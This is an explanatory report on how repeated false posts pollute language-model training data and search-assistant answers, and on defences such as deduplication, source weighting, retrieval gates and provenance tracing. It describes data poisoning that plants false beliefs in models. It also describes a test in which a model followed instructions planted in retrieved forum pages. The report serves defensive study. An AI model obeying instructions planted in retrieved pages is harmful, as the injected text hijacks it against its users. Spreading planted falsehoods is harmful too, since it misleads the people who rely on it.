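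Size does seem to matter elsewhere. Other tests that she cites found chatbots especially likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), which examines AI answers about a contested referendum, found that trustworthy Icelandic material was scarce or missing for many of its questions.

Waight and colleagues found that models were more favourable to governments when prompted in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is a correlation, and a favourable answer isn't necessarily false. The choice of chatbot can matter as much as the language. In Russian-language tests from 2024, *LLMs as information warriors?* (2024) found that the share of wholly or partly inaccurate answers ranged from 10% for Perplexity to 48% for Gemini.

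An assistant can also search in languages other than the user's. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR about cases where a chatbot found the only debunking of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish. So the amount of accurate text in the user's language matters less if the assistant also searches in others.

### Recent claims

Even a claim about somebody famous can be a data void for its first few hours or days. GCDI's *Data Voids*, a summary of Golebiewski and boyd's report, explains that many voids are harmless until a news event makes large numbers of people search for the same term. The model's training data won't include the event, so the assistant depends on what its searches find. False pages can appear immediately, before reporters have had time to check the claim.

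NPR's test suggests that the disadvantage doesn't have to last. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots about claims that had first appeared in roughly the previous eight months. On average, the chatbots debunked them about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled the month before. But publishing a correction doesn't guarantee accurate answers. CivilNet's question still produced wrong ones months after the outlet had exposed the videos.

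These tests don't isolate the effect of recency, because the newest claims also differed in subject and in how much attention they received. A better test would compare models' answers about the same claims on the day they appeared and after fact-checks came out.

### Reworded copies

Under the standard of 99 to 1, seven paraphrases of one report still count as one report. In practice, though, paraphrases are harder for software to remove than exact copies, and they look more like reports from separate witnesses.

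The earlier experiments don't isolate the effect of rewording. Schuster and colleagues used exact copies, Lu and Zhang's articles added new details, and *Layer of Truth* varied the style of its statements but included no comparison with exact copies. To measure the effect in a particular assistant, a tester could compare how it responds to one post, seven exact copies of that post, and seven paraphrases that add no facts. The comparison is fair only if the assistant's software doesn't remove the exact copies before the model sees them.

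### Ranking questions by risk

Nobody can test every question an assistant might receive. The evidence supports starting with questions whose accurate answer has few independent origins, especially if false pages already appear in searches. These checks help to find them:

1. **Trace the accurate answer.** Count how many sources established it separately. If fifty pages lead back to one gazetteer, count one.
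2. **Search as a user would.** Note how many of the pages an assistant is likely to fetch contain the false claim, and whether any contradict it. A single false page can be enough if nothing does.
3. **Look for wording that only the false story uses.** An unusual name or an invented event can turn a well-covered subject into a void.
4. **Ask the model several times with search switched off.** If its answers vary or it already favours the false claim, fewer posts should be needed to mislead it.
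5. **Check the date.** Give priority to claims that are too new for the model's training and that nobody has yet investigated.
6. **Repeat the searches and questions in every language the assistant serves.** A question can be low-risk in English and high-risk in Icelandic.
7. **Consider the harm.** Between two equally vulnerable questions, test first the one that more people ask or that could hurt someone. A wrong drug dose matters more than the age of a lighthouse.

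## Filtering and weighting the training data

Developers can limit the effect of false posts by choosing which text to train a model on and how often to repeat it. Most of these choices don't require anyone to know which claims are false. That makes them practical for billions of documents, but they can also remove accurate text or reduce its influence.

### Choosing which sources to admit

A developer can leave a site out of the training data. This works best against a propaganda network with known addresses, but other sites copy the network's articles. For example, a blocklist of known government and news sites would have missed 88% of the Chinese state-coordinated news in the open training set mentioned earlier.

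Leaving out all forums would exclude the posts about Carrow Point, but also a lot of information found nowhere else. A less drastic option is for developers to collect forum pages a few months after people write them, which gives moderators time to remove spam and other users time to object. The training data would then cover less about recent events, and the delay wouldn't help if nobody noticed the false date.

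### Removing duplicates

Developers remove duplicates mainly to train more efficiently. In the *Olmo 3* pipeline, removing exact copies cut the filtered corpus by about two-thirds, to 12.7 billion documents, and two more rounds of deduplication cut it to 9.7 billion.

Suppose a corpus already contains the sentence "The Carrow Point light first shone in 1874." The table compares it with an exact copy, two rewordings and the true claim. The similarity score is the number of neighbouring word pairs the two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct pairs across both.

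| Sentence | Word pairs in common | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The Carrow Point light first shone in 1874. | 7 of 7 | 1.00 |
| Apparently the Carrow Point light first shone in 1874. | 7 of 8 | 0.88 |
| Carrow Point had no working lighthouse until 1874. | 1 of 13 | 0.08 |
| The Carrow Point light first shone in 1847. | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |

Exact duplicate removal catches only identical texts. The software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, and deletes any later text with the same hash. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a paper on tools for preparing training data, describes doing this after normalising the text to remove trivial differences in formatting. Adding a word such as "Apparently" still changes the hash, so this method misses the altered copy.

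Near-duplicate removal would also catch the sentence with "Apparently". Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so developers use MinHash, which reduces each document to a short list of numbers. The share of numbers that two lists have in common is an estimate of the documents' similarity. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes lists of 112 numbers, split into 14 bands of 8. The software compares two documents only if all the numbers in at least one band match. For documents with similarity $J$, the probability of this is

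$$1 - (1 - J^8)^{14},$$

which is about 92% when $J$ is 0.8 and 5% when it is 0.5. If the estimated similarity then exceeds 0.8, the documents go into the same cluster, and the software keeps one document from each cluster. (This pipeline uses five-character pieces of text, so its scores would differ from those in the table.)

Catching the sentence about having no working lighthouse requires semantic duplicate removal, which compares meanings. A model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. Software then computes the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a paper on checking claims, adds this step because MinHash misses paraphrases. Its software keeps the first version of a claim and removes any later one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.70.

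Both near-duplicate and semantic removal can treat text with the true date and text with the false date as duplicates. The true sentence in the table scores 0.75, which is below a threshold of 0.8 but above one of 0.7. On a full page, changing one year leaves almost all the text the same, so a page with the false date would match the accurate page it was based on. Embeddings of the two dates would probably be very similar too. The software would then delete one of the pages, and if it keeps whichever came first, it could keep the wrong one. The pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) handles this case better. It ranks documents by source priority and quality and removes the lower-ranked one, so a harbour authority's page could outrank an altered copy on a forum.

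#### What duplicate removal misses

These methods usually compare whole documents, while a forum comment is only part of one. If the same comment appears under 40 different articles, the pages can still differ enough that all 40 are kept. Semantic removal may also miss the comment. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) describes splitting long documents into chunks of 512 tokens and averaging their embeddings, so one comment barely changes a long page's average. The last round of the Olmo 3 pipeline looks for passages that recur across documents and might catch the comment, although it is meant to remove boilerplate.

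Near-copies can also survive when developers deduplicate a corpus in separate parts. The Olmo 3 team split the corpus into 32 parts and ran MinHash separately on each. If 40 near-copies of a page were distributed among those parts at random, about 23 would survive this round, because MinHash would keep one in each part that contained any.

Removing duplicates can increase the share of false text. Suppose 50 travel sites copied the true date word for word from a gazetteer, while 30 forum users gave the false date in their own words. Removing word-for-word copies would leave one statement of the true date and 30 of the false one.

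| Duplicate removal | Passages giving 1847 | Passages giving 1874 | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 30 | 38% |
| Exact and near | 1 | 30 | 97% |
| Semantic, merging only claims that agree | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The last row assumes that semantic removal works perfectly and leaves one passage for each date. This is fair if all the forum users took the date from the same post. If they had looked it up independently, merging their posts would throw away real evidence.

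Some developers partly reverse duplicate removal. *FineWeb2* (2025), a paper on a multilingual training set, reports that models benefited from "rehydration", which repeats documents in training based partly on how many duplicates they had. A widely copied falsehood could regain some of its influence this way.

These papers don't report whether removing duplicates made models accept fewer false claims, but Slocum and colleagues provide indirect evidence. When they kept the amount of training fixed but used far fewer different documents, each repeated more often, models accepted plausible false claims about as readily. Removing copies should therefore help if it reduces how often the model sees the claim. In another test, making the 40,000 documents more diverse had little effect on direct answers but made the model much more likely to apply the claim to related questions. Duplicate removal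 is also most likely to leave varied documents in place.

### How much equivalent text gets through

The best measurement of this gap comes from research on leaked test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for equivalents of questions from two programming benchmarks, CodeForces and MBPP. They used embeddings to find candidates in a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all the later training data, then had a language model judge whether each was equivalent. They found at least one equivalent for 76% of the CodeForces questions and all of the MBPP questions.

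They then applied the methods that developers use to remove leaked questions to the pairs they had found.

| Method | CodeForces pairs removed (%) | MBPP pairs removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any matching string of 50 characters (GPT-4) | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| Any matching sequence of 13 words (GPT-3) | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Full Olmo 3 method | 5.83 | 0.10 |
| MinHash at 0.8, with a 13-word match | 0.09 | 0.00 |
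| All methods tested, combined | 10.87 | 0.57 |

The percentages don't carry over directly to false claims. Spiesberger and colleagues counted two programming problems as equivalent if learning to solve one from the training data was enough to solve the other, even if they looked quite different. Two posts giving the same date are likely to share more words than two such problems. But a method that looks for matching words has the same weakness with false claims, because it can't recognise a reworded claim.

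Lowering the embedding threshold doesn't fully solve the problem either, because even among pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8, 15–40% were not equivalent. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend building a small, openly available model to classify whether two texts are equivalent and using it as a filter. For corpus pollution, that model would also have to treat 1847 and 1874 as different answers.

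### Weighting what remains

Once a corpus has one passage for each date, duplicate removal can't favour the true one. Source weighting can. A developer might use every reference page twice during training but only a quarter of the forum pages. If $n_F$ passages give the false date and $n_T$ give the true one, with average weights $w_F$ and $w_T$, the false share becomes

$$\frac{w_F n_F}{w_F n_F + w_T n_T}.$$

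If 30 forum posts give the false date 1874 and 10 reference pages give the correct date 1847, the false share is 75% without weighting. Weighting each forum post at 0.25 and each reference page at 2 lowers it to 7.5 out of 27.5, or 27%. In a data void with no accurate pages, the false share stays at 100% whatever the weights. Weighting would still help a little there, because the model would train on the false date a quarter as often.

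No one appears to have published an experiment that trained matching models with and without source weights and compared how many false claims they accepted. The case for weighting rests on the experiments described earlier, in which the share of false statements about a fact largely predicted the models' answers. Using weights to change that share should change the answers in a similar way, but this is an inference.

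Developers probably can't rely on the model to weigh sources by reliability, since credible-looking sources made little difference in Slocum and colleagues' experiments. But their paper cites earlier research suggesting that models can learn to trust reliable-looking documents, so the question is not settled.

A low weight on forums would also make the model slower to learn what reference works leave out or get wrong. Forums contain practical knowledge that those works omit, such as how to repair a discontinued boiler. If the gazetteer were wrong about Carrow Point, the first person to say so might be a forum user with a photograph of the foundation stone.

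Filtering out forum text or giving it less weight could do the most harm in smaller languages, where informal writing may be a large part of what exists. Giving extra weight to news organisations could also increase the share of text from state media in languages such as Uyghur, where that share is already large. It would be safer to set weights separately for each language and subject, and to use low weights mainly for the kinds of claim that forums often get wrong.

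### Keeping false text but labelling it

A developer might keep a false post and add a warning, so that the model learns about the rumour without accepting it. Slocum and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.3 70B. In one version, they began every training document with a notice that the document had been inserted to make models believe something false. In another, they added a longer notice that identified the false parts, and in a third, they called each text a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

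The notices reduced how strongly the model learned claims that contradicted basic knowledge, but had little or no effect on more plausible claims. The model could easily identify the notices when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, yet it still learned the claims, a problem called negation neglect.

The result is less surprising given that the model is trained to predict a post's text even when a warning appears above it. After "The Carrow Point light first shone in", the next token is still 1874, so training raises that year's probability. The model could learn to give 1874 only after a warning, but nothing in training forces it to.

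The researchers succeeded when they trained the model on conversations in which an instruction stated that the claim was false but told the assistant to pretend it was true. When they removed the instruction for testing, the model no longer accepted the claim. Placing the same instruction above ordinary documents did not fully prevent the model from accepting the claim, so a developer can't rely on adding it to forum pages.

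Labels might work better on real posts than on 40,000 documents written to support a claim. A good fact-check also gives the correct answer, whereas these notices only marked the claim as false. Until someone tests that difference, removing a known falsehood or replacing it with the truth is safer than labeling it.

### Keeping records

If a model later gives the wrong date, its developer needs to find out which training documents the model learned it from. That requires provenance records, which describe where each document came from and what happened to it. The developer has to save these records while building the corpus, because no filter can supply the information afterwards.

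| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Web address, collection date and, if known, publication date | Finding other text from the same source and working out which copy came first |
| A scrambled identifier for each post's author | Distinguishing 30 people from one person posting 30 times |
| The original text and any rewritten version | Checking whether rewriting changed a claim |
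| Each duplicate cluster, with its size and the reason for keeping one copy | Recognising that one document stands for 50 |
| Filter versions and source weights | Rebuilding the same corpus with one choice changed |
| Training stages and the number of times the model saw the document | Estimating the dose |

Researchers also need a search tool that can find different wordings of a claim in the records, since a list of web addresses doesn't show which pages mention Carrow Point. Storing all this is expensive, and even a scrambled identifier can threaten people's privacy if someone links it to a real account. The records can't establish whether a claim is true.

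Open data lets outsiders find mistakes too. Spiesberger and colleagues could search Olmo 3's training data only because its developers had released it. They found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark that the Olmo team used to report the model's performance. The team has since fixed the error. Outsiders can't check a commercial model this way if its training data is secret.

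### Testing the choices

Before training a large model, a developer can train smaller ones on corpora that differ in only one respect, such as the weight given to forums. The FineWeb2 team tested duplicate removal this way, training models in several languages on 350 billion tokens of text from before and after the removal. The team was measuring general data quality, but developers could add questions about false claims to such comparisons.

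The tests should include the high-risk questions identified earlier and tasks that depend on their answers. They should also cover what filtering might damage, such as practical advice, facts in smaller languages and true claims that first appeared on forums. The developer should test the models before and after instruction tuning, which can hide or reduce a learned falsehood. A small model may respond differently from a large one, so the developer should also run the same tests on the final model.

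### Repairing a trained model

If a false claim gets past the filters, the developer can train the model further on the truth or try to make it unlearn the falsehood. Fore, Singh and colleagues compared these methods on Meta's Llama 2 7B in *Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models* (2024). They first trained the model on false answers to questions about climate change. They then used GPT-4 Turbo to judge whether the model's answers to other climate questions agreed with the true answer, contradicted it or gave different but compatible information.

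| Model | Agreed with the true answer (%) | Contradicted it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.7 | 6.4 |
| After false training | 31.4 | 41.6 |
| Repaired by training on true answers | 59.2 | 17.6 |
| Repaired by gradient ascent | 24.2 | 44.9 |
| Repaired by gradient difference | 41.1 | 11.2 |
| Given true answers in the prompt | 59.4 | 22.7 |

Gradient ascent is an unlearning method that reverses ordinary training, changing the weights to make the false text less likely. Here it left the model slightly worse. Gradient difference does the same but also trains the model on text it should keep. It produced the fewest contradictions of any repair method, but almost half of the answers neither agreed with nor contradicted the true answer. Training on true answers restored agreement almost completely, though the model still contradicted the truth nearly three times as often as the original model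 did.

Unlearning also requires examples of what to forget. Fore and colleagues had the exact false answers they had used in training, but a developer without good records might have to guess which false claims were in the training data. The study tested only question answering, so its results don't show whether the repairs carried over to other tasks.

Corrective training may not fully undo the effects of false claims in the training data. In Tian and Rizoiu's correction experiment, described earlier, false capitals had replaced the true ones in the training text. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in 96–100% of direct comparisons but picked the right card in Guess the Capital on 10.8% of boards, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Copies never trained on the false capitals picked the right card 88.4% of the time after the same corrective training.

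The correction itself caused much of the drop in performance. Before it, the falsely trained models still picked the right card on 81–94% of boards. Afterwards, their answers to the game's true-or-false questions were almost random. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions for which that was correct and to 49.0% of those for which it wasn't. They rarely returned to the false capitals, picking them on only 25 of 825 boards. The models passed the direct test but could no longer use the same facts in the game.

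The outcome was much better when the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, as they usually would on the web. Correction again restored the direct answers, and the models then picked the right card on 82.7% of boards, down from 88.8% before correction. Some truthful controls also got worse at the game, so the false statements may not explain the drop. Both experiments used one small model and three training runs, and a large assistant might recover more fully.

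A developer who corrects a false date should test both the date and the tasks that use it. If the correction damages those tasks, it may be safer to return to a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the false posts, and continue training without them. This is expensive, and it is possible only if the developer knows which posts to remove and when the model was first trained on them.

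## Weighting sources and checking provenance at answer time

The operator of a search assistant can't control what people post on forums, but can control what happens to a page between the search and the answer. That matters because filtering training data does nothing about a thread that somebody posted this morning. A careful operator would take five steps:

1. Screen the retrieved pages for spam and for instructions aimed at the assistant.
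2. Group the pages that repeat the same claim.
3. Trace each group to its origin, the person or record that first made the claim. This is a provenance check.
4. Weight the origins by how reliable they are.
5. Answer, or abstain if the evidence is too evenly balanced.

No one appears to have published a test of a system that does all five. Researchers have tested parts of the process, nearly always on stored pages and often with small models.

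Suppose a search about the Carrow Point light returns ten pages. Eight are forum posts that give the false date, 1874. The other two, the harbour authority's logbook and a newspaper report from the week the light first shone, give the true date, 1847. Two of the posts copy the oldest one word for word, four reword it and one links to it. All eight also name the same widow as the tower's donor, a detail that appears nowhere else. The writer of the oldest post was recalling a childhood visit, so all eight posts rest on one person's memory. The logbook and the newspaper report each contain details that the other lacks, which suggests that neither copied the other.

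We start with even odds between the dates and assume, as in the earlier example, that an independent forum claim doubles the odds of its date and each record multiplies the odds of its date by 5. The odds of 1874 are then $2 / (5 \times 5)$, or 2 to 25. The table compares this result with those from less careful ways of counting.

| How the operator counts the evidence | Odds of 1874 | Probability of 1874 |
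|---|---|---|
| Ten pages, each with a factor of 2 | 64 to 1 | 98% |
| Ten pages, with a factor of 5 for records | 256 to 25 | 91% |
| Three origins, each with a factor of 2 | 2 to 4 | 33% |
| Three origins, with a factor of 5 for records | 2 to 25 | 7% |

Giving the records more weight barely helps if each copy still counts separately. Grouping the copies puts the true date ahead even without weights. The factors of 2 and 5 are made up, and a real operator would have to estimate them by checking how often each kind of source is right.

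### Screening retrieved pages

A retrieval gate is a small model that scores each page before the assistant's main model receives it. *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution* (Ghadamyari and Habibi, 2026) tests several gates. The best, Kev-4B, answers fixed questions about a page, including whether it contains instructions for an AI and whether it is filler or written to mislead. It takes 76 milliseconds per passage.

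The paper's main results are about hidden instructions. When forum-style pages contained planted instructions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model followed them on 27.9% of questions, despite a warning in its prompt. Cleaning the pages' code and asking for citations reduced this to 13.6%, and adding the gate reduced it to 5.7%. The gate wrongly removed 4 of 186 harmless pages that contained instructions for human readers. These are good results against indirect prompt injection, but this check would let the lighthouse posts through.

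A separate test in the paper is closer to corpus pollution. For each of 200 search questions, the researchers mixed ten original passages with up to 20 pages of misleading clickbait written by a language model. The search software ranked the pages, and the Llama model answered from the top ten. The gate removed clickbait either from those ten or, before ranking, from the whole collection.

| Where the gate worked | Accuracy with one-third clickbait (%) | Accuracy with two-thirds clickbait (%) |
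|---|---|---|
| No gate | 44 | 28 |
| On the top ten, without replacing removed pages | 78 | 23 |
| On the whole collection, before ranking | 84 | 83 |

Accuracy without any clickbait was 84%, and the gate brought accuracy back close to that level when it screened the whole collection. When clickbait was most common, screening only the top ten pages left an average of 0.8 per question, too few to answer from. An operator should therefore fetch more pages than the model needs and screen them before choosing the best.

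Screening more pages wouldn't help with a data void, where there may be no good pages further down the list. This test always included ten original passages to fall back on. The clickbait was also easy to recognise. Kev-4B scored 96% of it above 0.7 on the question about misleading text, compared with 1.2% of the original passages. A short, sincere forum post with the wrong year has none of the marks of clickbait, and the researchers did not test such posts.

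#### Screening for machine-written text

Some filters look for text that a language model probably wrote. Lu and Zhang tried one on the fabricated news articles from their forecasting experiment. It removed articles with suspiciously low perplexity, meaning that a language model could predict their text unusually well. At a threshold that discarded 5% of genuine articles, it removed every fabricated one. But when the researchers slightly changed how they generated the articles, 69% got through the filter and still raised the average forecast by 0.174, compared with 0.215 for the original articles without a filter.

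Even a perfect detector of machine-written text could not determine whether a page is accurate. People write false forum posts too, and many accurate pages are now partly written by language models. Ghadamyari and Habibi cite an earlier experiment in which AI-written pages filled most of the search results but hardly affected accuracy, because they were rewrites of accurate pages.

#### Removing the odd ones out

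*Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) introduces a filter called GLAD for systems that label claims as true, false or something in between. For each claim, a search returns 20 sentences of evidence. GLAD scores how much each sentence differs from the others in meaning and vocabulary, then discards the ten that differ most.

The researchers added five generated false sentences per claim to the collection of evidence used in training. These made up 3.1% of one collection and 7.4% of another, but up to 35.2% of the sentences that searches returned. The false sentences did the most damage on the LIAR-RAW benchmark, where the system's F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) fell by about half. GLAD recovered 73–80% of that loss. Of two existing defences, TrustRAG recovered 47–70% and RAGDefender recovered 3–8%.

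GLAD removed 70–86% of the false sentences, but discarding ten of 20 sentences at random would already remove half of them. On clean data, the filter changed the F1 score by no more than 0.012, less than the usual variation between training runs, so it seems to do very little harm.

These results are weak evidence about protecting a live assistant. The false sentences were only in the training evidence, and searches during the final test used a clean collection. Qazi and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulated attacker didn't adapt to the filter. A flood of forum posts poses a bigger problem, because GLAD treats unusual sentences as suspect. If eight posts give 1874 and two records give 1847, GLAD would probably treat the records as suspect.

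### Grouping copies and tracing them

The methods that developers use to remove duplicates from training data can also group retrieved pages. Grouping is easier with only ten or twenty pages, because software can compare every pair and a language model can read them all. Pages should be grouped by individual claim, since one thread may contain both dates. The operator should also keep the list of pages in each group. Schuster and colleagues warn against removing duplicates without considering their sources, because two witnesses who independently say the same thing are better evidence than one.

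Whether two pages make the same claim is a question about their meaning. Whether one depends on the other is a question about history, and a model can't settle it from the wording alone. Several clues help:

- **Links and attributions.** A post that links to another post, or names a newspaper as its source, shows where to look next.
- **Dates.** A page can't have copied something that didn't yet exist, although sites sometimes change or misreport their dates.
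- **Shared peculiarities.** If eight posts name the same otherwise unknown donor, they probably have a common source, even if no two sentences match.
- **Details of their own.** A report that adds something its writer could only have learned first-hand is more likely to be independent, unless the writer made it up.

The last clue is the least reliable online, since a language model can add convincing details to any number of copies and vary their format. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, each fabricated article took one of eight angles, such as a breaking report or an expert roundtable. It is safer to treat reports as dependent until there is evidence that they are independent, such as an archive reference that someone can check.

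Tracing requires extra searches, and in a data void it may end at a deleted thread. The software may also mistakenly merge two independent posts. No published experiment seems to have measured how many false answers tracing prevents or how many good answers it loses, so the benefit in the worked example is only a calculation.

A successful trace shows where a claim came from, but not whether it is true. The person who remembered 1874 might have been right, and the harbour authority's clerk might have miscopied the year. A valid digital signature likewise shows that the harbour authority published a page and that nobody has altered it since, but the page can still contain a mistake. The trace is still useful because it replaces eight posts that nobody can check individually with one memory that somebody can compare with the logbook.

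### Counting agreement between sources

Software can check how well pages' claims agree instead of tracing the pages. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence based on the idea that true claims tend to recur across sources while false ones contradict each other.

MIRAGE splits the retrieved passages into sentences and treats each sentence as a claim. A small model then judges whether claims from different passages support or contradict each other. The software also searches for evidence against the most important claims. It gives each claim $c$ a score:

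$$s(c) = \log(1 + n) + 0.5\,t + 0.3\,r,$$

where $n$ is the number of claims that support it, $t$ is a rating of the website between 0 and 1, and $r$ is its relevance to the search. Next, it removes claims that contradict too many others. If the remaining claims come from at least two websites and aren't almost entirely contradictory, the assistant's model answers from those claims. Otherwise, MIRAGE withholds the search results and tells the model to answer from memory and be open about its uncertainty.

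To test it, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini add factual errors to accurate passages. They then scored each answer's factuality out of 100, based largely on how many of its claims a separate web search supported. The table shows averages across four sets of questions.

| Retrieved passages | GPT-4o-mini, no defence | GPT-4o-mini, MIRAGE | GPT-5-mini, no defence | GPT-5-mini, MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
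| All accurate | 85.3 | 87.6 | 82.7 | 83.6 |
| Half with errors | 53.9 | 83.4 | 54.4 | 80.5 |
| All with errors | 39.9 | 78.0 | 37.7 | 73.7 |

Without search, the two models scored 75.9 and 70.3. The middle row is the most impressive because MIRAGE scored much higher there than the models did without search. In the bottom row, it blocked the search results for every question, so the improvement came from ignoring them. MIRAGE also blocked the results for 12.8% of questions when all the passages were accurate. This didn't lower the average score, but it would hurt answers to questions about recent or obscure subjects, where the model's memory is least useful.

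#### Why a flood could defeat it

The errors in this test suited MIRAGE because GPT-4o-mini altered each passage separately, so the false passages were likely to contradict one another. A flood of forum posts, by contrast, repeats the same falsehood. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated misinformation could look trustworthy to their system, and the lighthouse example shows how.

MIRAGE rates forums at 0.2 and official sites at 0.8. If every link of support or contradiction among the eight posts and two records has a strength of 1, and relevance is left out, each post scores $\log 8 + 0.1 = 2.18$ because seven other posts support it. Each record scores $\log 2 + 0.4 = 1.09$. To decide which claims to remove, the software adds the strength of a claim's supporting links to its score and subtracts the strength of its contradicting links.

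| Claim | Ungrouped: score + support − contradictions | After grouping the posts |
|---|---|---|
| A forum post giving 1874 | 2.18 + 7 − 2 = 7.18 | 0.10 + 0 − 2 = −1.90 |
| A record giving 1847 | 1.09 + 1 − 8 = −5.91 | 1.09 + 1 − 1 = 1.09 |

Claims with negative totals lower the overall score, so MIRAGE would remove the two records and keep the false date. If the posts came from at least two forums, they would also pass the test for variety of websites. Once the operator groups the posts by origin, the same rules remove the false date and keep the records. MIRAGE's extra search for contradicting evidence might change the first result, but only if more such evidence exists.

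Taking a vote has the same weakness. Lu and Zhang had their forecasting system make a separate forecast from each article, plus one without any articles, and take the median. This cut the effect of one fabricated article from 0.13 to 0.028. It also improved accuracy when there were no fabricated articles, lowering the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222. But five fabricated articles still raised the forecast by 0.132, because they often outnumbered the genuine ones, and a median gives no protection once most of the votes are false.

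#### Filters that lose too many good answers

Luo and Chen tested four defences on FORGE, their benchmark of shopping recommendations in which three of the ten retrieved pages promoted an invented brand.

| Defence | What it does | Effect on invented brands | Effect on real recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior filter | Keeps a brand only if the model could name it without any pages | Removed in 95% of cases | 68% lost |
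| Agreement filter | Keeps a brand only if it appears in at least four of the ten pages | Removed in 90% of cases | 63% lost |
| Sceptical prompt | Tells the model to distrust unfamiliar brands and look for agreement | Recommended 10.5 points more often | No filter applied |
| Re-ranking | Puts edited publications first and user-written pages last | Recommended in 42.1% of cases, down from 50.4% | None discarded |

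The first two filters remove most invented brands but also nearly two-thirds of the real recommendations. The trade-off would be worse in normal use because most searches don't contain a planted brand. If 1,000 searches each produced one recommendation and 10 of the searches were polluted, the agreement filter would stop at most 9 false recommendations. It would also discard about 620 good ones if it removed them at the same rate on clean searches as in the test.

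The agreement filter's threshold also happened to be one more than the number of altered pages, so a fourth altered page could have brought the invented brand up to it. The prior filter doesn't have that weakness, but it rejects anything the model hasn't already learned about, and new information is one of the main reasons to search.

### Giving some sources more weight

Luo and Chen's conclusion that none of their defences is usable as it stands seems too harsh on re-ranking. It lowered the rate of false recommendations in all six models tested and discarded no real ones, so it may be worth including alongside other defences. It removed only 17% of the false recommendations because the altered pages were still in the prompt, just further down.

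The sceptical prompt did much worse, raising the rate at which the six closed commercial models recommended invented brands by an average of 24 points, and by 44 points in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The six open models changed little. Luo and Chen suggest that warning a model about unfamiliar brands draws its attention to a name it would otherwise have passed over. Whatever the reason, an operator can't assume that telling an assistant to be careful is harmless.

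A stricter form of weighting excludes every source that isn't on an approved list. When Lu and Zhang kept only the 2,000 publishers that appeared most often in their archive, fabricated articles from obscure websites had no effect, and ordinary forecasts were just as accurate. The defence failed completely when the fabricated articles carried an approved publisher's name, because the filter didn't verify the label. Lu and Zhang recommend provenance that nobody can forge, such as signed news feeds and verified web domains. A list of approved publishers would also exclude every forum.

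#### Training a model to discount repetition

Schuster and colleagues found that models favoured a claim from social media over one from a government agency if the social media claim appeared twice. To counter this, they trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B (the student) to answer prompts containing a repeated table the same way the original model (the teacher) answered them without the repetition.

The quantity they minimised in training was

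$$L = 0.2\,D(t_U, s_U) + 0.8\,D(t_U, s_R),$$

where $t$ and $s$ are the teacher's and student's answer probabilities, $U$ marks a prompt without repetition and $R$ one with it. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. The first term keeps the student's ordinary source preferences close to the teacher's, and the second penalises it for changing its answer because of a repeated table.

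They trained the model on claims from newspapers and named individuals, then tested it on claims from government agencies and social media users, prompting it to consider credibility. In the table, a positive number means the model favoured the government's claim. The figures for repeated claims are the model's preference without repetition minus the effect of repetition.

| Rival to the government's claim | Original model, no repetition | Original model, rival repeated | Trained model, no repetition | Trained model, rival repeated |
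|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claim with no source | 29.6 | −16.3 | 21.5 | 12.0 |
| A claim from social media | 3.4 | −29.8 | 9.1 | 1.9 |

When the competing claim had no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. When the competing claim came from social media, the effect fell by 78.3%, and the trained model still favoured the government after the repetition, though by less than 2 points.

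This is the most direct attempt to remove the weakness that makes a flood of posts effective, and it worked on kinds of source the model hadn't seen in training. But Schuster and colleagues tested it on only one small model, with invented facts and tables that were exact copies, and they don't know whether it would work in realistic searches. They also didn't report how often the model gave false answers or whether the training harmed its other abilities. A model trained to ignore repetition may also ignore a second, independent source that gives the same date.

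### The case against source weighting

Models already weight sources, but not always well. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from six companies on tasks such as recommending news, choosing research papers and picking online shops. Several had strong, predictable preferences for particular sources. These preferences could outweigh the content and persisted when the prompt told the models to avoid them. The researchers attribute an apparent left-leaning skew in news recommendations to the models' trust in certain outlets rather than to what the articles said.

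An operator who adds weights on top of these preferences may count a source's reputation twice. The preferences also varied with the model, the task and the way the source appeared, so weights that work for one assistant may be wrong for another. But the preferences exist whether or not the operator adds weights, and people can at least inspect and correct explicit weights applied by software outside the model.

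Authorities also make mistakes. Schuster and colleagues point out that companies can lobby or capture institutions, and that people on the margins of society sometimes give a more credible account of what happened to them than the official one. A patient forum may describe a drug's side effect before any regulator does. An assistant that always sides with the regulator will be confidently wrong in those cases.

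Labels are also easy to fake or misread. The false rabies story reached DuckDuckGo's assistant through a site that presented itself as a news outlet. An honestly labeled source can still get the wrong weight. MIRAGE identifies forums by looking for the word "forum" in the web address, so a Reddit thread would probably get 0.5, the rating for an ordinary commercial site, instead of the 0.2 meant for forums.

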